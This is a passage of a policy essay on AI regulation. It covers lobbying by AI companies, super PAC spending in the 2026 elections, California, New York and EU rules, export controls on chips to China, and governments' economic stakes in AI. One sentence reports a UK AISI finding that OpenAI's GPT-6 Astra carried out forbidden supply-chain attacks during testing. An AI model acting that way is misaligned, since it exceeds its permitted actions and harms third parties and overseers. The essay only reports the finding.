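The filings also list the subjects each company lobbied on. According to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*, Anthropic reported lobbying on chip export controls, children's online safety and the order that renamed AI, while OpenAI reported lobbying on cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, safety oversight and copyright. But companies don't have to disclose which side they took. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA*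 (2026) points out that a declared expense doesn't show that any decision changed.

Spending figures also leave out the cheapest form of access, which is talking directly to political leaders. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks all spoke to President Trump shortly before he called off the May signing of his order on frontier models. The version he later signed had a shorter review period, as some companies had wanted, though Trump may have needed little persuading.

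### Expertise, jobs and promises

Legislators who want to know whether a safety test is practical usually have to ask someone who runs such tests. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they know far more than officials do. Companies can also withhold information. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it disclosed less about the model than it had about earlier ones.

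Companies sometimes propose the wording of rules themselves. In 2022 OpenAI argued in a paper for EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could put it to high-risk uses. The final AI Act also doesn't treat general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves, but it still regulates the largest ones through separate duties.

People also move between companies and government. Wei's interviewees mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister who became a co-founder of the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an AI Act exemption that would have covered the company. They also mentioned a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer who went to Microsoft. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute that became CAISI, joined Anthropic in 2025, a few months after her institute had agreed to test its models. In the other direction, Sriram Krishnan left the investment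 firm Andreessen Horowitz to advise the White House on AI. None of these moves proves that anyone did a favour. Governments need people who understand the technology, and most of those people have worked for an AI company.

Legislators can model laws on companies' voluntary promises. Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, setting out which safeguards it would need as its models became more capable, and other developers wrote similar documents. California and New York now require large developers to publish a safety framework of this kind. One of Wei's interviewees suggested that a large company may want its existing practice turned into law because it would have little to change, while competitors would have to catch up. But a law based on practices that developers have already tried is also less likely to be unworkable.

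### What the campaign money bought in 2026

A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with the candidates it supports. It reports to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Two networks of these committees fought over AI in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. The table's spending and results figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

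| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Leading funders | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei; other safety advocates |
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. Other counts of the spending are lower. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a tracker that counted $79 million in AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats. The totals probably differ because a network also spends on things other than federal candidates.

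Public First reports spending more than its rival, so Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI was wrong about these two networks when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". His remark is closer to the truth about technology donors as a whole. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in the election cycle, mainly to Republicans. Musk spent more than $445 million, far more than both AI networks combined, though he has many political interests besides AI.

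*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First on condition that none of it went to elections. Amodei gave $1 million himself. The condition matters less than it seems, because a group whose other costs are covered can spend more of its remaining money on campaigns. Brockman and OpenAI's investors funded the opposing super PAC, Leading the Future. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising Sledge's analysis, adds that the PAC routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog alleges this broke disclosure rules.

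Meta set up its own political committees in 2025 and had committed about $65 million to them by February 2026. They focus on state elections, so federal campaign spending totals omit most of this money. A company worried about laws like California's may also benefit more from spending on state legislative races than on congressional ones.

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and co-author of the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. The result was not a clear win for the industry's money, because Bores had more AI money behind him than against him and the district will still have a representative who favours regulation.

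The attack may still have frightened other legislators, which is often the purpose of such campaigns. It certainly caused trouble for its funders. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested, and the investor Ron Conway announced that he wouldn't donate again. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

Both networks became more cautious after the primaries. By Sledge's count, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. In the last weeks, two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost a seat her party normally wins easily. The network also spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then backed state AI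 rules that the network's funders oppose.

Public First's clearest successes were the wins by Scott Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel in Colorado, who both wrote state AI laws. It gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. But 2026 was a very good year for Democrats, and both candidates might have won without the help.

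Candidates' election results also understate what the industry can get from campaign money. A bill needs to pass the House, usually win 60 votes in the Senate and get the president's signature, so its opponents need to stop it at only one of these steps. A few grateful senators may be enough to do that, even if voters dislike the senators' donors.

### Comparing the rules with what companies asked for

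Comparing a company's requests with the final text of the rules is a better test of its influence than election results or lobbying spending, which measure effort. A match doesn't prove regulatory capture, because officials may have agreed with the company from the start, or someone else may have persuaded them.

California's SB 1047 is the best-known apparent victory for AI companies. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill in 2024. Anthropic asked legislators to drop a proposed new state agency and to punish developers mainly after harm had occurred, among other changes. Legislators removed the agency and limited the state's power to sue before any harm. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Elon Musk supported it outright.

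Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, as most of the large developers wanted, but his stated reasons only partly matched theirs. OpenAI had argued that frontier safety was a matter for Congress, while Newsom accepted that California might have to act without it. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and might create a false sense of security. Taken literally, that is an argument for regulating more models. He also had political reasons to be careful, since Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress opposed the bill. A year later he signed the milder SB 53.

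New York's RAISE Act shows industry's influence more clearly, because legislators passed one version and Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated another before signing it. The negotiated version removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and cut the maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Much of the new wording follows California's law. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result while asking for a federal law.

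The companies didn't get everything they wanted in New York, which kept a much shorter reporting deadline than California's and added an office to oversee developers. Hochul could also defend staying close to California's text, because companies can more easily follow similar rules. But that reason can't explain why she chose the weaker rule on releases and the stricter one on reporting. She must have bargained over each, and removing the release ban mattered most to developers.

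Almost 1,000 people and organisations took part in drafting the EU's Code of Practice, but developers also had their own workshops with the drafters. The first draft, from November 2024, listed six systemic risks. The final version lists four that every signatory must assess, and no longer lists large-scale discrimination or automated AI research separately. Google and Meta had complained that the drafts demanded more than the AI Act does.

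The drafters kept the basic requirement for outside testing but gave companies exceptions. Google signed the text despite its complaints, while Meta refused. If Meta had controlled the drafting, it would presumably have got a text it was willing to sign.

The EU's Digital Omnibus is easier to compare with what companies wanted, because they had made a precise written request. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act's main duties for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Omnibus delayed the duties for high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months but did not delay those for general-purpose models.

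Even the delay that companies won came partly because the technical standards they were supposed to follow for high-risk systems weren't ready. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had also called publicly for deregulation in October 2025, a month before the Commission proposed the Omnibus. Birhane and colleagues cite this as an example of a political leader helping to undermine existing rules. She may equally have been expressing her own opinion about the European economy, and the text of the Omnibus isn't enough to tell which.

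Industry has had its worst defeats on preemption, where it asked for the most. Both attempts in Congress in 2025 failed, the first almost unanimously. Broadband Breakfast reported that the trade group CCIA asked Connecticut's governor in May 2026 to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill, but he signed it. The preemption clause in the FRONTIER Act may now be narrowed to leave stricter state laws in place.

These cases suggest that companies do best when they ask for changes to a few clauses late in a negotiation that few voters follow, and worse when they ask legislators to give up regulating a whole field in a public vote. They have also been better at removing limits on release than at avoiding duties to report and disclose.

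### Why would a company ask to be regulated?

Some developers ask for stricter rules than governments have offered. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has warned that companies may invoke safety to get a "moat" of rules that keeps competitors out. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of this in 1971, arguing that established companies welcome strict rules, such as licences, because newcomers find them harder to satisfy.

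*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies the theory to AI, arguing that worried legislators turn to the dominant companies for advice, though these companies have their own interests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI companies would lobby a central regulator for protection, as would lawyers, teachers and others whose work AI threatens.

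The other explanation is that a company may want to be more careful but can't afford to do it alone. Amodei makes this argument when he calls for developers to pace themselves together. *Pacing the Frontier*, which was signed by employees, makes it too. Suppose companies A and B are each deciding whether to spend three months on extra safety work before a launch. The table gives their hypothetical profits in billions of dollars.

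| | B waits | B launches now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A earns 9, B earns 9 | A earns 6, B earns 11 |
| A launches now | A earns 11, B earns 6 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

A earns $2 billion more by launching now than by waiting, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both launch now and earn $8 billion each, although each would have earned $9 billion if both had waited. A rule that makes both wait is therefore worth $1 billion to each.

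If there is also a small competitor that can't survive a three-month delay, the rule drives it out, and A and B each gain another $500 million from its customers. They now have both motives, and their public support for the rule doesn't show which matters more. But if legislators exempt the small company, A and B lose the $500 million and keep the $1 billion. A company that wants its main rival to wait will still support the rule, while one that wanted only to keep out small competitors will lose interest or fight the exemption.

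By this test, Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 looks better than the moat theory predicts, because it exempts developers below a certain size. The test isn't conclusive. Training a frontier model costs so much that few small companies could compete anyway, as one of Wei's interviewees pointed out, so Anthropic gives up little by exempting them. The rules might still hurt a larger competitor that has spent less on safety. Anthropic could also gain customers if the law confirmed its reputation for caution.

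OpenAI's record also doesn't fit the simple theory that AI companies seek regulation to keep out competitors. Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, when his company had the clearest lead. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. If the theory were right, OpenAI should have wanted licences more as competition grew. But the president had changed too, and Altman may simply have been telling each set of politicians what they were ready to hear.

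Companies' private positions would be better evidence than their speeches. Wei and colleagues note that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private. If legislators published the amendments that companies send them, outsiders could check whether a company that praises audits in public is asking to weaken them in the draft. Anthropic's public letter on SB 1047 is an example of how useful such disclosure is, because it shows that the company supported the bill's aim while trying to limit enforcement before harm occurred.

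Another useful piece of evidence is which sacrifices a company makes when its competitors don't have to. Anthropic's trial wait between model generations is much shorter than the one it wants for the whole industry. This is roughly consistent with the second explanation, that a company will make a small sacrifice alone and a larger one if others do the same. If Anthropic dropped even the short wait as soon as a competitor pulled ahead, its promise would look weaker, but its claim that companies can't slow down alone would look stronger. It would be much harder to excuse a company that fought a binding version of its own proposal.

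The most ambiguous request is for antitrust protection when companies share information, which OpenAI has lobbied for. Companies need some protection of this kind to warn each other about dangerous behaviour in their models, but a cartel could also use it to agree on launch dates and prices. Congress could limit the protection to safety findings and require companies to give regulators a copy of everything they share. These limits would be a small burden for an honest company, so lobbying against them would be informative about a company's motives.

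## How do governments' own economic stakes shape policy?

A government can favour AI companies even if nobody lobbies it, because the companies it might restrain can help provide things it wants. Ministers want growth and tax revenue, and their departments want capable software.

### Growth and share prices

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% from July to September 2026, according to the Commerce Department's first estimate. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that business investment grew at a rate of 12.7%, the fastest since 2020, and investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4%. President Trump told reporters five days before the midterm elections that "the country is doing unbelievably well."

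Estimates of AI's share of recent U.S. economic growth vary with the accounting. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, attributes about 1.3 percentage points of growth to AI investment, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) cites an estimate that AI accounts for about one-third of growth.

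But American companies import much of this equipment, and gross domestic product (GDP) subtracts imports. If a company buys $10 billion of chips made in Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $10 billion and GDP stays the same. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that in the third quarter AI-related investment added about as much to growth as AI-related imports took away. That calculation doesn't separate the construction of data centres and power stations, which creates more work inside the country. Even so, AI's direct contribution was probably much smaller than the investment figures suggest.

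AI also affects growth through share prices. Consumer spending grew at a 3.8% rate in the third quarter, although total wages had risen only 0.6% in a year after inflation. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* infers that richer households were spending their stock-market gains. If so, a rule that frightened investors could also reduce consumer spending.

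In November, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost roughly $1 trillion in market value within days of the resignation of its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Lau and colleagues report that Trump and Vice President Vance then pressed the board to reinstate him, which it did. Trump is also a close ally of Huang, so the share price may not have been his main reason for intervening.

The AI investment that Treasury officials celebrate may also be raising the government's borrowing costs. The National Memo's commentary mentions a common view that AI spending explains most of the past year's rise of about one percentage point in the interest rate on ten-year government debt, though its author isn't sure.

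### Governments as tax collectors, shareholders and customers

Local governments often have the most to lose. Virginia's legislative auditors found in 2024 that data centres supplied up to 31% of local revenue in areas where the industry was well established. A county that depends on data centres to fund its schools will want them to stay busy, regardless of which AI models they run.

Some governments own part of the industry. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of it from grants it had already awarded the company. Intel sells far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, so the stake gives Washington only a weak interest in frontier models. France has a more direct interest because its public investment bank, Bpifrance, has invested in Mistral, which the AI Act regulates.

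In November 2023, during the final negotiations on the EU AI Act, France, Germany and Italy argued that developers of general-purpose models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The final Act imposes binding duties on these developers instead. The French company Mistral was lobbying for lighter rules at the time, so it is hard to tell how much of France's position came from that lobbying and how much from the wish for a French AI industry.

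Governments also depend on frontier developers as suppliers. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The House version of the 2027 defence bill would set up a framework to bring AI models onto military systems faster and a programme to track and fix AI failures across the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. A military customer wants reliable software, which is partly a safety aim, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that it may also want fewer built-in limits.

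### Competition for data centres and laboratories

In February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit, President Macron announced €109 billion of planned AI investment in France, and within days the European Commission presented a plan to mobilise €200 billion across the EU. The Gulf states are competing too. In November 2025 the United States authorised G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

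This competition can weaken safety rules because one country gets the investment while everyone shares the risk. Suppose a country makes up 4% of the world economy. If it drops a safety rule, it attracts a data centre worth $10 billion to its economy but adds $100 billion to the damage that AI can be expected to cause worldwide. If that damage falls evenly, the country's net gain is:

$10 billion − (4% × $100 billion) = $6 billion

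The rest of the world loses $96 billion. These figures are invented, and dropping the rule might not attract the investment, because cheap electricity and quick planning permission probably matter more to a company choosing a site. The EU's duties for frontier models apply to any developer that sells in the EU, so a developer can't escape them by building its training data centre in another country.

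### Selling Nvidia's H200 to China

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Business Standard's *Nvidia resumes production of AI chips for sale in China* reports that in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang, Trump agreed to let the company sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government got 25% of the revenue. The administration argued that older chips like the H200, which is one generation behind Blackwell, were safe enough to sell. Huang said Trump didn't want to give up foreign markets unnecessarily.

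The US government collects its share as an import tariff because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Nvidia's chips, which are made in Taiwan, therefore have to enter the United States before going to China.

A Commerce rule of January 2026 replaced a presumption that officials would refuse such sales with a case-by-case review. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an exporter has to certify several things:

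- The sale won't delay any order from an American customer.
- Total shipments of the chip to China will be no more than half of its shipments to customers in the United States.
- The buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory in the United States will test a sample from each shipment.

The laboratory that tests an exporter's chip can't have a financial interest in any party to the sale. Federal law doesn't require a similar independent test before a company releases a frontier model. Testing a chip is much simpler than testing a model, though, because the laboratory only has to confirm that the chip is no more powerful than the exporter claims.

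By May 2026 the US Commerce Department had approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, which had asked for 3.4 million, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Four of the buyers (Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD) are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to China's military. Commerce allowed these four a combined 272,000 chips, or 31% of the approved total. The department said its January rule had added significant security requirements.

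None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and in July a Commerce official told Congress that very few had. Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the three months to 25 October, before it stopped shipping, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Forkast, citing Reuters, gives a price of roughly $27,000 per chip, which would mean:

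$2.4 billion ÷ $27,000 ≈ 89,000 chips

That is about a tenth of the number approved. The estimate is rough, partly because AsiaOne also relays a report that about 600,000 H200s are in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's permission to enter mainland China. At the same price, those would be worth about $16 billion, so Nvidia probably hadn't counted most of them as sales.

China itself did the most to limit the deliveries. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that China wants its companies to buy chips from domestic makers such as Huawei, and that in August it was allowing H200 imports only case by case. According to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, Chinese officials also reportedly worried that the chips might contain hidden vulnerabilities because they had passed through American territory.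 The chips took that route so that the US government could collect its 25% tariff, so the tariff may have made them harder to sell.

The tariff on $2.4 billion of sales would be at most $600 million, or about 0.01% of the more than $5 trillion the federal government collects each year. Even if all 879,000 chips had shipped at $27,000 each, the government would have received about $6 billion. Revenue therefore can't have been the main reason for the decision. Trade relations with Beijing and Nvidia's access to a market that Huang valued at about $50 billion probably mattered more.

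The government's own interests are also hard to separate from lobbying here. Representative Gregory Meeks has raised Nvidia's reported $25 million gift towards the new White House ballroom, which he says came months before the approval, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

### The November rule on rented computing power

A Chinese developer that can't import the best chips can rent them in a foreign data centre. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department released a rule to limit this. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will give a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)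 puts this threshold at about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips.

That is far too few for frontier training. An H100 manages about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in a typical training run, so 750 of them manage about 3 × 10^17. To reach 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, they would need:

10^25 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 33 million seconds

That is just over a year, and the American threshold of 10^26 would take more than ten years. A developer could rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres, but it would struggle to train one large model across them.

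The rule can also cover chips already installed abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre needs authorisation if it later starts providing this much computing power to a Chinese-owned company. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the chips are going to American companies that meet reporting requirements.

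Commerce's announcement credits the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement inside the government and doubts that Commerce has the power to issue the rule. The June export order against Anthropic's models raised the same doubt, and Commerce had supported the Remote Access Security Act, the bill that would grant this power explicitly.

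### The chip bills in the defence package

In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded Congress to leave the Gain AI Act out of the annual defence bill. The act would have given American customers priority in buying advanced chips. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, says Nvidia spent $5 million lobbying against it.

A year later lawmakers were less receptive. By 4 December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the defence package, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*:

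- The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. (Lau and colleagues describe the ban in an updated version as permanent.)
- The Chip Security Act would have Commerce require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad.
- The Match Act would further restrict the chip-making equipment that China can buy, including from foreign companies such as ASML in the Netherlands.

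None of this was law yet. The ban on Blackwell-class chips also wouldn't cover the H200, so Commerce could still license the chip that started the dispute. Trump already says China shouldn't get Blackwells. As introduced, the AI Overwatch Act would have given Congress 30 days to block certain licences by joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). But a president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would usually need enough votes to override the veto.

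European interests are also at stake. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China. Under the latest version of the Match Act, American officials would first negotiate with allied governments. Companies could also service restricted machines in China with US permission, whereas an earlier draft would have banned such servicing.

The best argument against the chip bills is that they would give Huawei a protected home market in which to improve its products. But Beijing has already created much of that protection by limiting H200 imports, so allowing American sales might not prevent it.

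### Investment and safety in Britain

In July 2025 Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, signed a non-binding memorandum with OpenAI that covered both investment and safety. OpenAI agreed to explore investing in British data centres and using its models in public services, and to share technical information with UK AISI, which is part of Kyle's department.

The arrangement gave the department a reason to avoid upsetting a company it was also testing. But UK AISI has published unflattering results, including its finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out forbidden supply-chain attacks, so there is no obvious sign that investment softened its tests.

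Investment aims seem to have had more effect on legislation. In February 2025 The Guardian reported, citing party sources, that ministers had delayed Labour's promised AI bill because they wanted to stay close to the Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. That September, during Trump's state visit, American technology companies announced about £31 billion of investment in Britain. The companies might well have invested anyway, and ministers had other reasons to want good relations with Washington.

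### Pressures in the other direction

Governments can lose voters' support over growth from AI, as the exit polls and local votes against data centres suggested in November. Strong GDP growth does little to reassure voters who are paying more for electricity.

Insurers can charge more to cover risky activity without waiting for a law. Verisk writes standard policy wording that many American insurers use, and since January 2026 it has offered optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. A business that can't insure its use of a model may ask the developer for evidence that the model is safe. But liability insurance has limits, and no insurer could pay for a trillion-dollar catastrophe.

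Security agencies have a different job from economic departments. After a classified briefing in April with the CIA, NSA and other agencies, the Republican chairmen of two House committees called for ending China's access to American technology, including rented computing power (House Intelligence Committee, 2026). The November rule did part of what they wanted. But security officials also buy AI, and restricting Chinese developers doesn't make American models safer.

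An accident could quickly change how a government weighs its economic stake in AI. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, Germany shut eight of its own nuclear reactors within months. The two 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion. AI companies and their investors could lose far more if a serious accident led several countries to restrict frontier models at once.

### Can growth and safety support each other?

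A government that wants growth over ten years has good reason to prevent an accident that would turn the public against AI. Safety checks can also increase demand, because a hospital or bank may buy a model sooner if an independent expert has tested it. The head start that the American review scheme gives banks and utilities protects the economy with little loss from delayed sales.

This argument is convincing for short tests and security measures, but weaker for long pauses or limits on recursive self-improvement, which would directly reduce the investment that governments want. Politicians also get credit for a new data centre before the next election, while nobody can identify the accident that a safety rule prevented.

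Governments can reduce this conflict of interest by separating the officials who promote AI from those who oversee it. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, after critics complained that it was too close to the industry. CAISI, UK AISI and the EU's AI Office all belong to bodies that also promote AI. A separate regulator would still work for a government that wants growth, but its staff wouldn't have to answer to the minister who negotiates for data centres.

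## Do the measures serve the stated goals?

A government with mixed motives can still act coherently if its measures advance its stated goals and don't undercut each other. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, has a checklist that helps with part of this question. It appears in GAO's *Combating Terrorism* (2004), which judged seven strategies that the Bush administration published after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A good national strategy should contain:

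1. its purpose and scope, and how officials wrote it
2. a defined problem and an assessment of the risks
3. goals, with milestones and measures of progress
4. the cost, the sources of money and where spending would reduce risk most
5. who does what, and how they coordinate
6. links to other strategies and to the plans of lower levels of government

A strategy gets full credit for an item if it explicitly covers every element, even superficially, and partial credit if it covers some. Even under this lenient test, none of the seven strategies got full credit for goals, resources or links, so an AI plan with the same gaps would be quite normal. GAO also called strategies "starting points" and noted that later presidential directives had filled some of the gaps, so it is fair to consider later orders too.

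The list covers whether a plan has the right parts, but not whether the parts conflict or the goal is wise.

### The American plan, item by item

| Item | AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Later orders |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, scope, method | Partly met. It wants to win a "race to achieve global dominance" but doesn't define dominance | Partly met. Order 14409 has a clear purpose, but Order 14434 renames AI without a new definition |
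| Problem and risks | Partly met. Frontier models "may pose novel national security risks", with no estimate of likelihood | Partly met. Order 14409 cites "new national security considerations" and has agencies write a classified test |
| Goals and measures | Partly met. Many actions, almost no dates | Partly met. Order 14409 sets deadlines of 30 or 60 days but no measure of results |
| Resources | Partly met, barely. It names programmes that could pay but gives no total cost | Absent. Order 14409 is "subject to the availability of appropriations" |
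| Roles | Met. Many actions begin with "Led by" and an agency's name | Partly met. Order 14409 names agencies but leaves some technical roles unclear |
| Links | Partly met. It cites earlier orders and promises a research plan | Partly met. Order 14365 builds on Order 14179, but Order 14409 doesn't mention the Plan |

The Plan comes close to a measurable goal when its introduction stresses the importance of having "the largest AI ecosystem" (reproduced with commentary in the think tank CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan*, 2025). But the Plan doesn't specify whether officials should measure the ecosystem by computing power, revenue, foreign users or something else.

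GAO also says that strategies should define their key terms. The lack of a separate definition for "super intelligence" could hinder President Trump's plan to make companies use the term. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) explains that a binding rule would probably need a cost-benefit analysis. It would be hard to show that investors benefit from a new name for the same thing.

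Without measures of results, agencies can appear to make progress by producing documents. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked all 103 of the Plan's recommendations against public records up to 27 August 2026. It found that the administration had completed a public output for seven, partly implemented 54 and begun work on nine. It couldn't verify the other 33, some of which may involve work that isn't public. The record was strongest for recommendations that only required a department to issue something, such as guidance or a call for applications, and weaker for those that required someone to build a power line or sign a contract.

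The measures on biological risk fall short of the stated aim. Under the Plan, every institution with federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and this would be enforced "rather than relying on voluntary attestation" (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). Thirteen months later, the Wilson Center found no new government-wide enforcement. A 2024 framework still applied, under which suppliers attest that they follow the screening rules. The June 2026 order doesn't fill the gap, because its tests cover only hacking.

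Most of the money goes to growth. The Energy Department has offered about $1.9 billion for transmission upgrades, and a new national network of automated laboratories will get $400 million. CAISI's whole budget is $10 million a year. Power lines cost more than testers, so the difference alone is weak evidence that testing is underfunded. But neither the Plan nor the June order estimates what adequate testing would cost, so Congress can't tell how far short the budget falls.

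The Plan assigned roles clearly, but later decisions have blurred them. It put CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier models for national security risks. Less than a year later, Order 14409 let the NSA decide which models need closer review and left NIST, CAISI's parent body, with a consulting role. In October the Super Intelligence Force took over policy coordination. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the force's reported charter includes studying whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and hacking incidents. California already has a similar requirement for large developers.

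The link between measures and goals is weakest in the federal government's treatment of the states. The Plan promises not to interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". It doesn't explain how to recognise a prudent law, so a state legislator who read it could hardly have predicted that the White House would later oppose Utah's modest transparency bill as "unfixable".

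### Europe and China by the same list

The European Union does better on purpose, problem definition and roles. The AI Act explains what it covers, the Code of Practice names four risks that developers must assess, and the Act divides enforcement between the AI Office and national authorities. The EU only partly meets the other three items. It has targets for data-centre capacity but none for safety. It plans to invest heavily but has a small supervisory staff, and the AI Continent Action Plan doesn't explain how supervision should grow if European computing capacity triples.

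China is strongest on links and measurable goals, at least for adoption. The AI Plus targets have dates, and the Communist Party has included the initiative in its proposals for the next five-year plan, which local governments use to write their own. AI Plus has no overall public budget, so China only partly meets the item on resources. Its strategy is much less complete for catastrophic risks. The compulsory filing process mainly tests what chatbots say, while weapons and loss of control appear mostly in guidance. China's measures therefore serve its goals of wide use and political control better than its stated goal of keeping AI under human control.

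### Four apparent contradictions

**Licensing.** Order 14409, issued on 2 June 2026, disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreigners access to two of its models. The two are legally compatible because the order left agencies' existing powers intact. The disclaimer also concerned developing and releasing models rather than foreign access to them.

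The two measures fit together less well as policy, because the order promises cooperation. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' compliance with the voluntary scheme. If such actions increase compliance, the two measures support each other, but the scheme is less voluntary than the order claims.

The Action Plan calls denying advanced computing power to foreign adversaries "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security". Yet the US government has approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of chips to Chinese companies. Officials can defend this as selling older chips while withholding the newest, which might keep China a generation behind and earn money for American companies. That policy would be coherent if the government said how large a lead it wanted to keep and checked whether the sales were eroding it,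 but without a target, officials could use the policy to justify selling almost any number of chips.

In 2024, Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models, but the UK government still relies on agreements with developers. It may reasonably change its mind if the agreements work, and UK AISI's published tests suggest that they have been useful. But ministers haven't explained what would make them legislate. They could name a trigger, such as a developer refusing access to a model or delivering it too late to test. The threat of legislation would then give companies a reason to cooperate.

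The EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems, which conflicts with the AI Act's goal of protecting health, safety and rights. The delay has a practical reason, since companies can't easily follow technical standards that aren't ready, but job applicants screened by these systems will still wait longer for protection. The conflict matters least for frontier AI because the EU did not change the requirements for the largest models.

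### The case for vague goals

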